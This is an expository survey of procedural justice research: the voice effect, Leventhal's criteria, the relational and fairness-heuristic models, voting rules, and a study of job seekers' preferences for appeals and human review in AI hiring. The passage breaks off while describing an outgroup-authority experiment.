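# Procedural justice theory and the acceptance of collective decisions

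## What do researchers mean by a fair procedure and an accepted decision?

Procedural justice theory is a body of social psychology about how people react when an authority or their own group makes a decision that affects them. Its central claim is that people more readily accept a decision they dislike when they think it was made fairly. Psychologists call this the fair process effect. The research began in the 1970s with courtroom disputes and later spread to workplaces, policing and politics. Before then, psychologists who studied fairness had mostly asked how people judge the outcomes they receive, according to *Procedural Justice*, a history of the field by Bobocel and Gosse (2015).

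The words "fair" and "accept" each cover several different things in that claim, and studies differ in which of them they measure.

### Fair results and fair procedures

*The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs* (Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam, 2012) reports an experiment with 12 high school classes in Gothenburg, Sweden. The researchers offered each class a substantial sum of money, which it would either give to charity or keep for an activity of its choice. In half the classes the students voted by secret ballot, and in the other half the teacher decided. The researchers also varied whether the students could discuss the question first.

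Suppose a student wanted her class to keep the money, but the class gave it to the charity. The outcome was unfavorable to her, meaning only that it wasn't what she wanted. Her reasons needn't be selfish. Perhaps she hoped for a trip that a poorer classmate could never otherwise afford. She may still think the result fair, because the charity's patients need the money more than her class does. Whatever she thinks of the result, she can object to how the class reached it, for instance because the teacher counted the ballots alone and wouldn't let anyone check. Psychologists call the fairness of a result distributive justice and the fairness of the process that led to it procedural justice.

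People seem to distinguish, up to a point, between a fair procedure, a fair result and a favorable one. Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, cites hundreds of studies in which judgments of fairness were distinct from getting a favorable outcome or being satisfied with it. For *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the favorability of the outcome correlated with judgments of fairness at only .34 on average. People who got a favorable outcome therefore tended to find the process fairer, but the relation was loose. Judgments of a fair result and of a fair procedure correlated at .61, which suggests that people separate the two much less sharply than researchers' definitions do.

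### From the courtroom to a class vote

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker started the systematic study of procedural justice, and summed up their experiments in *Procedural Justice: A Psychological Analysis* (1975). They wanted to know which of two kinds of trial serves justice better. In an adversary trial, the kind used in the United States, each side's lawyer presents that side's evidence. In what they called an inquisitorial trial, the judge or a court investigator gathers most of the evidence.

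In one experiment, participants were accused of business espionage in a made-up case. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and told the rest nothing about their guilt. They then ran the trial in one of the two forms, delivered a verdict, and asked how satisfied people were and how fair the procedure had seemed. Both participants and onlookers favored the adversary form. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred it when choosing among four ways of presenting evidence.

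In their 1977 *Book Review*, Diamond and Zeisel were impressed by the care of the experiments but did not find the conclusion convincing. The participants were college students, who may be less willing than other adults to give power to a third party. More seriously, the laboratory's "inquisitorial" trial was at times a parody of real European trials, which also have opposing lawyers who can ask their own questions once the judge has finished. This objection weakens the comparison of legal systems more than it weakens the distinction that Thibaut and Walker drew from it, which is the part that lasted.

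Researchers divide control over a dispute into process control, which is control over the presentation of evidence, and decision control, which is control over the final verdict. Bobocel and Gosse consider one of the most significant findings of this research to be that people wanted procedures that left them process control even when somebody else decided the verdict. Disputants were often quite happy to give up decision control. In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976) had students in North Carolina and Hamburg compare 12 procedures, ranging from autocratic rule by a third party to plain bargaining. Based on earlier studies, they expected people to prefer procedures that gave disputants more control over the evidence and the third party more control over the decision.

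That makes sense for two opposing parties in court. It fits a group vote less well, because each member has a small share of decision control and may care about it. Voting also blurs the distinction, since a voter both states a view and has some influence on the result. The Gothenburg design separates the two reasonably well. Students who discuss the question before the teacher decides have a say but no vote, while those who vote in silence have little say beyond the vote itself. In Tyler's interviews, however, respondents who felt they had had a chance to state their case also tended to feel that they had influenced the decision (the correlation was .56), and Tyler combined the answers into one measure.

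Gerald Leventhal, a social psychologist who studied how people divide up resources, came at the problem from another side. Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, proposed six criteria by which people might judge a procedure. Applied to the class and its money, they look like this:

- Consistency means the same treatment for everyone, and over time. Every student gets one ballot, and the class votes the way it voted last term.
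- Bias suppression keeps the deciders' own interests and preconceptions out. The teacher who counts the ballots doesn't campaign for the trip.
- Accuracy calls for good information. Students find out what the charity does with its money before they vote.
- Correctability is the chance to reverse a mistake. Any student can ask for a recount.
- Representation covers the concerns of everyone whom the decision affects. Students at home with the flu can send in a ballot.
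- Ethicality is a match with people's moral standards. Nobody threatens a classmate for a vote.

Bobocel and Gosse write that most of Leventhal's ideas were speculative when he proposed them, and that later studies largely supported them. It is less clear how much each criterion matters. Four early studies found that consistency mattered most to people. In Tyler's interviews, seven things contributed independently to the judgment that the police or courts had acted fairly: the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance for representation, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and the absence of bias. Consistency was not among them, possibly because only a third of the respondents knew of a recent case among friends, family or neighbors to compare with their own. Members of a voting group can usually see how the others fare, so consistency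 may well matter more to them. Tyler also found that what people meant by a fair procedure depended on the situation and not on the kind of person he asked, so an organizer can't rely on a fixed list of criteria.

Later researchers mostly work with a shorter set of four elements. Voice is the chance to state one's views before the decision, with or without power over the result. The psychologist Robert Folger gave process control this name in 1977. Neutrality means that whoever runs the procedure is unbiased. Respect means treating people as full members of the group. The fourth element is trust in the decision-maker's motives, which Tyler measured by asking people how hard the police or the judge had tried to be fair. Neutrality, respect and trust are central to the relational model, which seeks to explain why people judge their own standing in the group by how an authority treats them.

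Researchers were late to include respectful treatment in their accounts of fairness. Robert Bies and Joseph Moag argued in 1986 that a decision has three sides: the result, the procedure, and the personal encounter in which someone carries out the procedure. Researchers still disagree about how to classify the encounter. Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001), in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice*, treat it as a separate kind of justice, "interactional justice", whereas researchers who study police and courts often count it as part of a fair procedure. The disagreement is mostly about labels, but it means that two studies of "procedural justice" may not have measured the same thing.

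### Changing a procedure and asking about it

In procedural justice theory, an authority or group uses a procedure to reach a decision, and the people concerned judge how fair the procedure was. Their judgment then shapes how they react to the decision.

The first two steps are easy to confuse, because researchers write "procedural justice was high" when they mean that people felt it was high. Thibaut and Walker studied both. Their espionage experiment was about what people felt. In another experiment, they first biased half of the decision-makers by reading them earlier cases in which the conduct at issue had mostly turned out to be unlawful. Everyone then heard 50 statements about a new case, 25 on each side. The bias swayed the verdicts more when a single presenter gave all the statements than when two opposed presenters gave 25 each. This finding is about the procedure's effect on verdicts,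 and it would hold even if every participant had thought the single presenter fairer.

A second difference is between changing a procedure and measuring people's opinions of it. Tyler measured opinions, using phone interviews to test how well people's judgments of fairness accounted for differences in their satisfaction and in their views of the authorities. On average, those judgments explained 24 percent of the variation that the favorability of outcome and treatment left unexplained. Favorability explained only about 1 percent of the variation that the fairness judgments left unexplained. But the fairness judgments covered the result as well as the procedure. Tyler also asked everything in the same call, so a person who was pleased with the police for some other reason could have called them fair because of it. The figures therefore can't establish that a police force that changed its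 procedures would have more satisfied citizens.

To find out how much a procedure affects acceptance, researchers have to change the procedure and measure acceptance. Suppose that a discussion before the vote raises the average fairness rating by half a point on a seven-point scale, and that each extra point of perceived fairness raises willingness to accept the result by 0.4 points. The discussion then raises acceptance by 0.2 points. The effect of procedure on perceived fairness, or of perceived fairness on acceptance, can look respectable by itself while the combined effect is tiny. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) observe that the field has no name for this combined effect. They add the outcome to the chain in a model with four paths, and contend that democratic governments can gain little acceptance for their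 policies by improving procedures.

### Accepting, complying, agreeing

Decision acceptance is the willingness to accept and comply with a particular decision. The student who lost the vote can accept the decision and still think her classmates chose badly, so acceptance doesn't require agreement. She can also comply without accepting it, because the money is gone and she can't change that. Sevier (2019), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, similarly distinguishes people who obey the law voluntarily, believing that legal institutions share their values, from people who obey it out of fear of punishment.

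Perceived legitimacy is a separate concept, the belief that an authority or a procedure is entitled to decide. It can outlast any one decision. The student may grant that the class had the right to settle the matter by vote and still bitterly resent the result.

Questionnaires pick out one or another of these, and the wording decides which. Tyler's interviews show the range:

| What the question is about | What Tyler asked | Answers |
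|---|---|---|
| Voice | "how much opportunity" they had to present their problem or case | 62% a great deal or some |
| Decision control | how much influence they had over the decisions | 41% a great deal or some |
| Fairness of the procedure | "how fair" the procedures were | 78% very or somewhat fair |
| Fairness of the result | how fair the outcome was | 80% very or somewhat fair |
| Satisfaction | how satisfied they were with the outcome | 69% very or somewhat satisfied |
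| View of the authority | "how often" the police treat citizens fairly | 53% usually or often |

None of these questions measures whether the person accepted the decision. Tyler measured reactions by satisfaction, feelings such as anger, and evaluations of the authorities. Older studies commonly measured reactions this way. When Folger and his colleagues coined the term "fair process effect" in 1979, they defined it by "greater satisfaction" among people who had had a voice. But losers can be dissatisfied with a result and still go along with it, and groups that vote depend on them doing so. In later experiments with school classes, Esaiasson and colleagues asked students directly how willing they were to accept the decision, while Persson and colleagues measured the perceived legitimacy of the procedure. Both measures rely on questionnaire answers and don't record what the students did afterwards.

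The apparent effect of a fair procedure can depend on which response researchers measure. Colquitt recounts a survey by Folger and Mary Konovsky (1989) of factory workers who had just learned of their latest raise. Workers' views of the procedure better predicted their commitment to the company and trust in their supervisor, while the fairness and favorability of the raise better predicted their satisfaction with their pay. A fair procedure may increase goodwill toward the decision-maker more than it increases acceptance of the decision, so researchers can't treat evidence about trust or legitimacy as evidence about acceptance.

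### Ballots and counts

When a group votes, "the procedure" includes two technical choices that people often run together. The ballot format is what a voter marks: one choice, approval of several options, scores, points or a ranking. The aggregation rule is the method that turns the ballots into a result. The format limits the rule, since nobody can recover a full ranking from a ballot with a single cross on it, but it doesn't settle it. Suppose that 25 students rank three uses for their money:

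| Students | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Party | Trip | Charity |
| 8 | Charity | Trip | Party |
| 7 | Trip | Charity | Party |

If the option with the most first places wins, the class has a party. If the teacher eliminates the option with the fewest first places (the trip) and counts those seven ballots for their second choice, charity beats the party by 15 to 10. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, the trip wins with 32 points, against 23 for charity and 20 for the party. The students' preferences and ballots are the same in all three cases, every student has had the same say, and the teacher may have been fair throughout.

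"Neutrality" can mean that whoever runs a vote is unbiased, but in voting theory it is a formal property of an aggregation rule: if every voter swapped two options on the ballot, the result would swap them too. A rule under which the class keeps its money for a party unless two-thirds vote to donate it violates formal neutrality, even if the teacher counts the votes honestly. A simple majority vote between the two options satisfies it, even if the teacher spends the whole lesson lobbying for the party. Calling the formal property "equal treatment of options" helps avoid confusion and leaves "neutrality" to describe the absence of bias in whoever runs the vote.

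## Why does having a say make a lost decision seem fairer?

People tend to judge a procedure fairer if it gives them a voice. Psychologists call this the voice effect, and Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley described it in 1990 as probably the best documented finding in procedural justice research. The reason is less settled. The student who wanted her class to keep the money may value a discussion before the vote because she could win people over, or because her classmates listened to her, even if nobody changed their mind. If people value a say only for its influence, a teacher who listens politely to arguments that will change nothing can't make losing any easier.

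### Voice without a better result

When Folger took up the question, the leading theory of fairness was equity theory. It holds that people compare what they get out of an exchange with what they put into it, according to *Voice Content* (Menke, 1990). They feel distress if someone else gets more for the same contribution, and they try to restore the balance. Fairness then depends entirely on who gets what, so being asked for an opinion shouldn't matter. J. Stacy Adams, the psychologist who developed equity theory, chaired Folger's doctoral dissertation committee in 1975, according to Folger's CV (2025).

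Folger's *Distributive and Procedural Justice* (1977) examined the combined effect of having a voice and getting an improved share on people who receive less than their fair share. Voice reduced their sense of injustice even when it did not improve the outcome. Equity theory can't account for that, since people felt better treated without getting any more.

But the finding doesn't rule out that people valued their voice for its influence. They could have thought they would get even less by keeping quiet, or that their complaint would pay off later.

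### A say that comes too late

Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental explanation, in which people want a voice because it improves their chances of a good result. A defendant who controls the evidence can put the best case to the judge, who is then more likely to accept it. On the non-instrumental account, being heard has value in itself. An authority who asks for people's opinions treats those opinions as worth having, and people take this as a sign that they count in the group.

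Ordinary voice offers influence and recognition together, so it can't separate the two explanations. Researchers need a kind of voice that can't change anything. One way to create it is to make a final decision, announce it, and only then ask people what they think. The explanations make different predictions about how fair this will seem:

| If people value voice... | Voice before the decision | Voice after a final decision | No voice |
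|---|---|---|---|
| only for its influence | Fairer than no voice | No fairer than no voice | Least fair |
| only for being heard | Fairer than no voice | As fair as voice before the decision | Least fair |
| for both reasons | Fairest | In between | Least fair |

Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether giving an opinion makes a procedure seem fairer even when it can't change the decision. They gave students a work task with a target to meet. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some gave it only after hearing that the target was final, and the rest had no chance to give it. Students thought the procedure was fairest when they could speak beforehand, less fair when they could speak only afterward, and least fair when they couldn't speak at all. Their sense of control explained some of the benefit of having a say, but not all of it.

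I think the gap between late voice and no voice is an imperfect measure of the value of being heard, and the gap between early and late voice is an imperfect measure of the value of influence. Asking people's opinion after the matter is closed can be faintly insulting, so late voice may convey less recognition as well as less influence. The gap between early and late voice would then overstate the importance of influence. It could also understate it. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, cite earlier research in which people who spoke after a decision often believed that they might still somehow affect their outcome. If so, some of the benefit of late voice comes from a mistaken hope of influence.

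A longer-term version of the instrumental account is harder to test. Menke describes a "self-interest model" that Lind and Tyler set out in 1988. In this model, people stay in a group because they expect to gain more from it over time than they would alone. Fair procedures reassure them that they will, so they can accept occasional losses. A student might welcome a discussion that can't save her trip because a class that listens will probably treat her well next term. Fixing the decision in advance removes her influence over it but not her hope of better treatment later. That hope probably matters less in a laboratory, where students may never see the experimenter again, than in a class that will vote together for years.

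### Do people with a voice expect to win?

According to the instrumental account, having a say makes people expect a better result, and this expectation makes the procedure seem fairer. Hildreth and colleagues found that researchers had not directly tested whether having a say raises expectations, so they gave some people a say and asked everyone how likely they were to win.

In their first experiment, 129 undergraduates had five minutes to list unusual uses for a cardboard box. The experimenter promised a $5 prize to the more creative half. Some students then explained in writing why the judge should consider their ideas more creative than other people's. The experimenter told the others that participants normally got to make this case, but that they would write about their hometown instead. Everyone answered questions about fairness and their chances of winning before learning the result.

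Half the students would win regardless, so giving everybody a voice couldn't improve everybody's chances. Yet having one made them more optimistic, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations. People seem to forget that their rivals have the same advantage. Hildreth and colleagues compare this to an earlier study in which students gave themselves a 70% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on TV sitcoms, but only a 6% chance in one on the plants of the Amazon.

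The evidence supports the first step but not the second. Students with a voice rated the procedure fairer than the others did, at 6.88 compared with 6.48 on an eight-point scale. Yet students who expected to win rated it hardly any fairer than students who expected to lose (the correlation was .035). The abstract's claim that expectations account for part of the voice effect is stronger than the results warrant, since neither of the two experiments detected any contribution from them.

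The second experiment had 355 participants and split those without a voice into two groups. The experimenter openly denied one group the chance to make their case, as before. With the other group, the experimenter never mentioned that such a chance existed. Hildreth and colleagues also asked participants how valued and respected they felt. The average answers, again on eight-point scales, were:

| | Voice | Voice never mentioned | Voice openly denied |
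|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure | 6.58 | 6.28 | 6.09 |
| Feeling valued and respected | 5.63 | 5.49 | 5.23 |
| Reaction to the session after the result | 6.02 | 5.77 | 5.70 |

Participants who had a say rated the procedure 0.49 points fairer than those the experimenter had denied one. Feeling valued plausibly accounts for between 0.10 and 0.37 points of this difference, while the estimate for expecting to win is within 0.05 points of zero. This is the best evidence here for the non-instrumental account, but it shares a weakness with Tyler's interviews. Participants rated how valued they felt and how fair the procedure was in the same questionnaire (the ratings correlated at .67), so liking the experimenter could have raised both.

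The middle column shows people who had never heard about a chance to speak. Those with a voice found the procedure only slightly fairer than this group did, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. Feeling valued didn't detectably explain it either. Some of the benefit that experimenters attribute to voice may therefore be the harm of being refused it, especially since many of them openly deny voice to the comparison group. Hildreth and colleagues suggest that participants in the middle group had no reason to expect a say. In a class that always discusses its votes, a teacher who skipped the discussion without comment would probably offend students as much as one who refused it.

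Voice also mattered less than winning. After hearing the result, winners rated their experience 0.66 points higher than losers did, while having a voice raised ratings by about 0.3 points. The benefit of voice did not differ significantly between winners and losers, so it was not confined to people who got what they wanted. But these ratings covered things like whether participants liked the experimenter and enjoyed the session, not whether they accepted the judge's verdict.

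In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair students found the procedure, but actually speaking did not. The benefit of voice therefore probably does not come from the relief of expressing one's views. It could still come from respect or influence, since an invitation to speak shows respect even to people who decline it and gives them a way to influence the decision if it seems to be going against them.

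Menke's own experiment tested both influence and respectful treatment. He gave 104 undergraduates a simulated performance appraisal, varying how much influence their comments seemed to have and how fairly the person in charge treated people. More influence and fairer treatment each raised ratings of the procedure's fairness. Menke also compared the students' written comments, separating those meant to change the result from those that merely expressed a view, and found no differences between the conditions. People seem to use a chance to speak in much the same way whether or not it can get them anything, so it is hard to tell from their comments why they value it.

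These experiments support both explanations, but their relative importance depends on what is being compared. The advantage of early over late voice suggests that real influence makes a procedure seem fairer. An inflated hope of winning explains little or nothing. Recognition explains a good part of the difference between having a voice and being openly refused one, but perhaps not much of the difference between having a voice and never having thought about having one.

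### Does an appeal matter more when mistakes are common?

In all these experiments, people had a say in a decision that a person made. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) examined the question in automated hiring, where software may reject applicants before anyone reads their applications. If people value a procedure for the mistakes it can fix, they should value it more when mistakes are more common, but the number of mistakes shouldn't matter so much if they value it for what it conveys about their standing.

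Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States for a conjoint experiment. In this method, researchers show people pairs of made-up options, vary the features at random and work out from people's choices how much each feature matters. Each job seeker saw eight pairs of hiring systems and picked the one they would rather have evaluate them. The researchers had published their hypotheses and planned analyses before examining the data. The features changed the chance that people would choose a system as follows:

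| Feature of the hiring system | Change in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens applicants first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | +28.5 |
| Human re-review after a rejection (appeal) | +15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start (opt-out) | +12.9 |
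| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

The appeal provides the clearest test. Suppose human reviewers overturn half of all wrongful rejections. Out of 100 qualified applicants, appeals would then reverse the rejections of 5 if the system wrongly rejects 10, and of 15 if it wrongly rejects 30. An applicant who cares only about fixing mistakes should therefore value the appeal more when the system makes more errors. But the appeal's effect on people's choices hardly changed when the error rate tripled, and Wang and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points in either direction. The same was true of the opt-out.

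They draw the same conclusion about the bias audit, but on weaker evidence. The audit met only their looser standard, which counts any change below 5 points as negligible, a large margin for a feature worth 6.8 points in total. The value of having a human decide even fell a little, from 28.5 points at the lowest error rate to 23.9 at the highest, though the drop was statistically significant in only some models.

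A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. Job seekers slightly preferred a human who decides after seeing the AI's suggestions to one who sees only the applicants the AI has let through. Only the first human can catch someone the AI would wrongly reject, so this preference should have grown with the error rate, but it stayed the same.

This is good evidence against the simplest instrumental account, but weaker evidence that people value procedures as a sign of respect. The researchers told job seekers that an appeal was available but not how well it worked. People may have assumed that a company with bad software would also run bad appeals, which would cancel out the greater need for them. Or they may have taken the appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate suggested. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and add that distrust of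 unaccountable systems would produce the same results as a concern for dignity.

The experiment also differs from losing a group decision. Nobody had applied for a real job or received a rejection, and participants gave up nothing to get the extra features. An appeal comes after the decision and can overturn it, so it resembles Leventhal's correctability at least as much as voice. Most importantly, hiring decisions concern one person, who may be able to apply elsewhere, while a student who dislikes her class's decision can't vote in another class instead.

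### When nobody seems to listen

In a 1987 study, Tyler found that voice without influence over the decision made a procedure seem fairer only if people thought the authority had considered their views. A judge can rule against someone and still show that she considered their argument, for instance by answering it. If she reads her email while they speak, they get little of the recognition that was supposed to make speaking valuable.

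Consideration and influence are easy to confuse because people often infer one from the other. An official who changes nothing after a hearing may have weighed every objection, but the people who objected see only that nothing changed. The political scientist Stacy Ulbig argued for the importance of influence in "Voice Is Not Enough", a 2008 article on trust in government and assessments of policy. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) called political voice a key driver of trust in public institutions and examined, among other things, whether people feel able to influence government decisions. A link between trust and feeling able to influence decisions is weak evidence about whether a government can earn trust by listening without changing course.

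Voice can also backfire. Menke cites a 1985 warning by Tyler and two colleagues that people may feel more unjustly treated, and less satisfied, when they can speak but have no control over the decision. Folger and his colleagues had found something similar in 1979, which psychologists call the frustration effect. People who had spoken, lost, and then learned that a peer also thought the result unfair were more dissatisfied than if they'd had no voice.

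Someone who loses an argument can suppose that the decision-maker heard it and honestly disagreed. The peer's opinion probably matters because this is harder to believe when a peer who looked at the same result also found it unfair. The invitation to speak then begins to look insincere. Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues (1996) acknowledged in *Elaborating Procedural Fairness* that enough conflicting data had accumulated to call the role of voice into question.

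Repeated consultation should make frustration more likely. In the experiments by Lind, Kanfer and Earley and by Hildreth and colleagues, people spoke once, to an experimenter who had never ignored them before. People can easily excuse one fruitless consultation, but by the fifth they have good evidence about whether anyone is listening. A benefit found in an hour-long experiment may therefore not last in a group that consults its members every month. Group members also talk to each other, so someone who lost is more likely to hear that the result was unfair.

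## Why do neutral and respectful treatment matter, and to whom?

A discussion before a vote can leave a student feeling slighted even if she has her say. Suppose the teacher thanks the other students by name for their arguments but shrugs at hers. The shrug doesn't change the vote, so someone who cared only about influence could ignore it. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler tried to explain why people don't ignore it, first in the group-value model of 1988 and then in the relational model of 1992, which applies the same idea to authorities.

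### Treatment as a sign of standing

Both models assume that people draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to, and so want to know whether the group regards them as full members. Teachers, judges and managers act on the group's behalf, so their conduct is a useful clue. The student sees the shrug and concludes that she counts for less in the class than the others. She therefore judges the discussion unfair, which makes her less willing to accept the result. If the teacher had thanked her too, she would have concluded that she counted as much as the others, judged the discussion fair and been more willing to accept the result, whatever the class decided.

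The relational model focuses on respect, neutrality and trust in the authority's motives. The middle column below defines each, following Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) in *Procedural Context and Culture*, and the last column lists what a person could infer from each.

| | What people look for | What they can infer about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Treatment with the dignity due to a full member | The group counts them in |
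| Neutrality | A decision that rests on a full, open and accurate look at the facts | Nobody else gets special favor |
| Trust in motives | Willingness to consider their needs and an effort to be fair | They can expect decent treatment next time too |

An authority can have some of these qualities without the others. A registrar who applies the same rules to everyone but treats them all with contempt is neutral but not respectful. A judge may be courteous and sincerely want to help, yet misread the evidence because he has a low opinion of people from one part of town.

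### Disputes in four countries

Lind and colleagues tested the model on disputes between individuals. In their first study, 729 students in Berkeley, Osnabrück and Hong Kong recalled a recent dispute, most often about rudeness, and rated how the two sides had dealt with it. In the second, 345 students in Berkeley and in Sendai, Japan, imagined falling out with someone over a debt or an insult. They rated persuasion, negotiation, mediation and arbitration as ways of settling the matter.

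The table shows how well each factor predicted ratings of fairness, holding the others constant. A weight of .42 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on respect rated the procedure .42 standard deviations fairer.

| | Recalled disputes | Imagined dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | .42 | .25 |
| Neutrality | .24 | .29 |
| Trust in motives | .13 | -.06 |
| Voice | .12 | .05 (not significant) |

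Respect and neutrality predicted fairness in both studies. Trust in motives did so only in the first, and its weight in the second was slightly negative, which fits poorly with a model that treats all three as equally important. Trust mattered more when a third party stepped in. In the recalled disputes, it correlated with fairness at .73 among students who had relied mainly on a mediator or arbitrator, and at .56 among the rest. Lind and colleagues think this is because people pay most attention to whatever worries them most, and a third party can force a result on them. *The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects* similarly argues that unfair procedures should damage trust most when a leader has a lot of power.

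Only 74 students had relied mainly on third parties, however, and they may have done so because they knew somebody they trusted. The second study avoids this problem because everyone rated all four methods. The difference was in the same direction but smaller (.31 against .20).

The studies also suggest an explanation for the voice effect: having a say makes a procedure seem fair because people take it as a sign of respect and of a decision that will rest on the facts. In the recalled disputes, the correlation between voice and fairness fell from .57 to .10 when Lind and colleagues controlled for respect, neutrality and trust. In the imagined dispute, it fell from .40 to .03. For that dispute, they also estimated the separate routes from voice to fairness. A rise of one standard deviation in voice went with a rise of .73 standard deviations in respect, and a rise of one standard deviation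 in respect went with a rise of .46 standard deviations in fairness, so the route through respect carries about .34 (.73 × .46). The route through neutrality carries about .40 (.84 × .48). They detected no direct route.

The wording of the questions may explain some of this. The first study measured voice partly with the statement "My views were considered and taken into account", and trust partly with "What I wanted was considered in arriving at a solution". Anyone who agrees with one will probably agree with the other, so controlling for trust also removes part of what the voice questions measure. This is less of a problem for the routes through respect and neutrality, because their questions overlap less with those about voice.

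The neutrality measure has a different weakness. It is closer to a measure of accuracy, one of Leventhal's criteria, than of an absence of bias. Lind and colleagues used a single question about whether the facts decided the matter. They dropped a second question, about bringing issues into the open, because it didn't fit well with the first in Hong Kong and Japan.

### Treatment as a substitute for missing information

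According to the self-interest model, people also value neutrality and respect because both suggest that an authority will treat them well over the years. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* describes a study in which Salvadorans evaluated their government and a procedure for seeking redress when someone had violated their rights. Trust, neutrality and standing affected their judgments of fairness through concerns about both resources and relationships. Therefore, the fact that people respond to respectful treatment does not by itself show that they care about their standing for its own sake.

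Fairness heuristic theory, which Lind developed with the psychologist Kees van den Bos, holds that people use the fairness of an authority's procedures as a rough guide to whether they can trust it, and so to how much they should invest in the group. They need a guide because anyone who cooperates with an authority risks exploitation. People often can't tell whether the authority will abuse its power, but they can see how it treats them. They can also use procedure to judge a result when they don't have enough information to judge it directly. An employee who gets a 3% raise without knowing what her colleagues got can't tell whether 3% is fair, but she may assume that it is if her manager followed a proper process.

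Van den Bos and Lind extended this into a broader theory in *Uncertainty management by means of fairness judgments* (2002), proposing that fairness helps people cope with uncertainty of any kind. In *Uncertainty management* (2001), van den Bos had found that people reacted more strongly to a procedure's fairness after thinking about being uncertain. Van den Bos and Miedema argued in *Toward understanding why fairness matters* (2000) that thoughts of death should have a similar effect, and reported three experiments on the question. A reminder of death gives people no information about whether an authority is honest, so the heuristic theory alone can't easily explain such an effect. The relational model could explain it if frightened people want reassurance that they belong.

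Van den Bos proposes in a later chapter (*Trust in Social Institutions*) that people who feel unsure of themselves can become more distrustful of those who have power over them. If so, uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people easier to win over.

To separate the accounts, an experimenter would need to vary what people know about an authority independently of their attachment to the group it represents. If people use treatment to fill gaps in their knowledge, it should matter much less once they have solid evidence about the authority, even to devoted members of the group. If they infer their standing in the group from treatment, it should matter to devoted members and matter little to people with no attachment, regardless of how well they know the authority.

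The existing evidence doesn't clearly separate the heuristic theory from the relational model. *Trust in authorities as a boundary condition to procedural fairness effects*, a study of tax compliance, cites a 1998 finding by van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Lind that voice affected perceived fairness most when people didn't know whether an authority was trustworthy, and less when they knew either way. The heuristic theory predicts this result. But a defender of the relational model might have expected it too, because someone who knows that an authority means well has already learned something about her own standing.

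### Who weighs treatment, and who weighs results?

If people care about how they are treated because of what it implies about their place in a group, treatment should matter most to those who identify with that group. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996), in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*, examined this by surveying four ethnically based work unions at a public-sector organization. Employees described a conflict with a supervisor and rated how the supervisor had treated them, how favorable the outcome was, and how willing they were to accept the decision. The analysis covers 221 employees whose supervisor had a different ethnic background.

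Huo and colleagues then divided the employees by whether they identified strongly with the organization, their ethnic group, or both, leaving out those who identified weakly with both. The weights show how well treatment and outcome predicted acceptance of the decision.

| Strong identification with | Employees | Weight of treatment | Weight of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organization only | 35 | .50 | .24 (not significant) |
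| Both | 73 | .55 | .27 |
| Their ethnic group only | 62 | .11 (not significant) | .71 |

Employees who identified with both groups responded much like those who identified only with the organization. A strong ethnic identity therefore did not make people indifferent to how a supervisor treated them, as long as they also felt part of the organization. Those who identified only with their ethnic group decided whether to accept a decision mainly by what they got from it. They did notice how the supervisor behaved, since treatment still predicted how fair they thought the procedure was (.39), but it made no detectable difference to whether they accepted the decision.

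These figures warrant caution because only 29% of the people who received the survey returned it, and 35 employees is a small group. The answers also overlap heavily. Ratings of treatment and outcome, together with identification, accounted for 86% of the variation in employees' overall reactions, which suggests that many employees had one general opinion of their boss that influenced every answer. Huo and colleagues also acknowledge that good treatment may lead people to identify with an organization. The employees who felt no attachment to it may have been those whose supervisors had treated them badly for years. The pattern may not carry over to group votes, because identification can have the opposite effect when a decision binds a whole group.

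People's beliefs about hierarchy also seem to matter. Psychologists use the term "power distance" for how much inequality between authorities and subordinates a person considers proper. The four studies in *Cultural Values and Authority Relations* found that people who favored less power distance gave more weight to how an authority treated them and less to whether the outcome was favorable. Nationality made less of a difference in the dispute studies by Lind and colleagues, where the only reliable national difference was that respect predicted fairness more strongly among American than Japanese students.

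Newcomers are also likely to be sensitive to how they are treated. De Cremer and Tyler discuss research on new members of organizations, who want to reduce uncertainty about their standing and so give a lot of weight to signs of how others see them. For a newcomer, the need for information and the wish to belong are hard to tell apart, and the relational and uncertainty accounts predict much the same behavior.

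### Authorities from outside the group

The employees who identified only with their ethnic group may not have cared what an outsider thought of them, or they may have expected a supervisor from another group to favor his own side even if he listened politely. *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* (Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers, 2008) tested whether expectations of bias could explain such reactions, in two experiments with 128 Swedish students each.

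In the first experiment, students imagined working in the Blue department of a company. A manager from the Red department had to choose between them and a Red employee for an attractive post. Students read that the manager either often or never favored his own department, that he either did or didn't let the candidates make their case, and that he then chose one of them.

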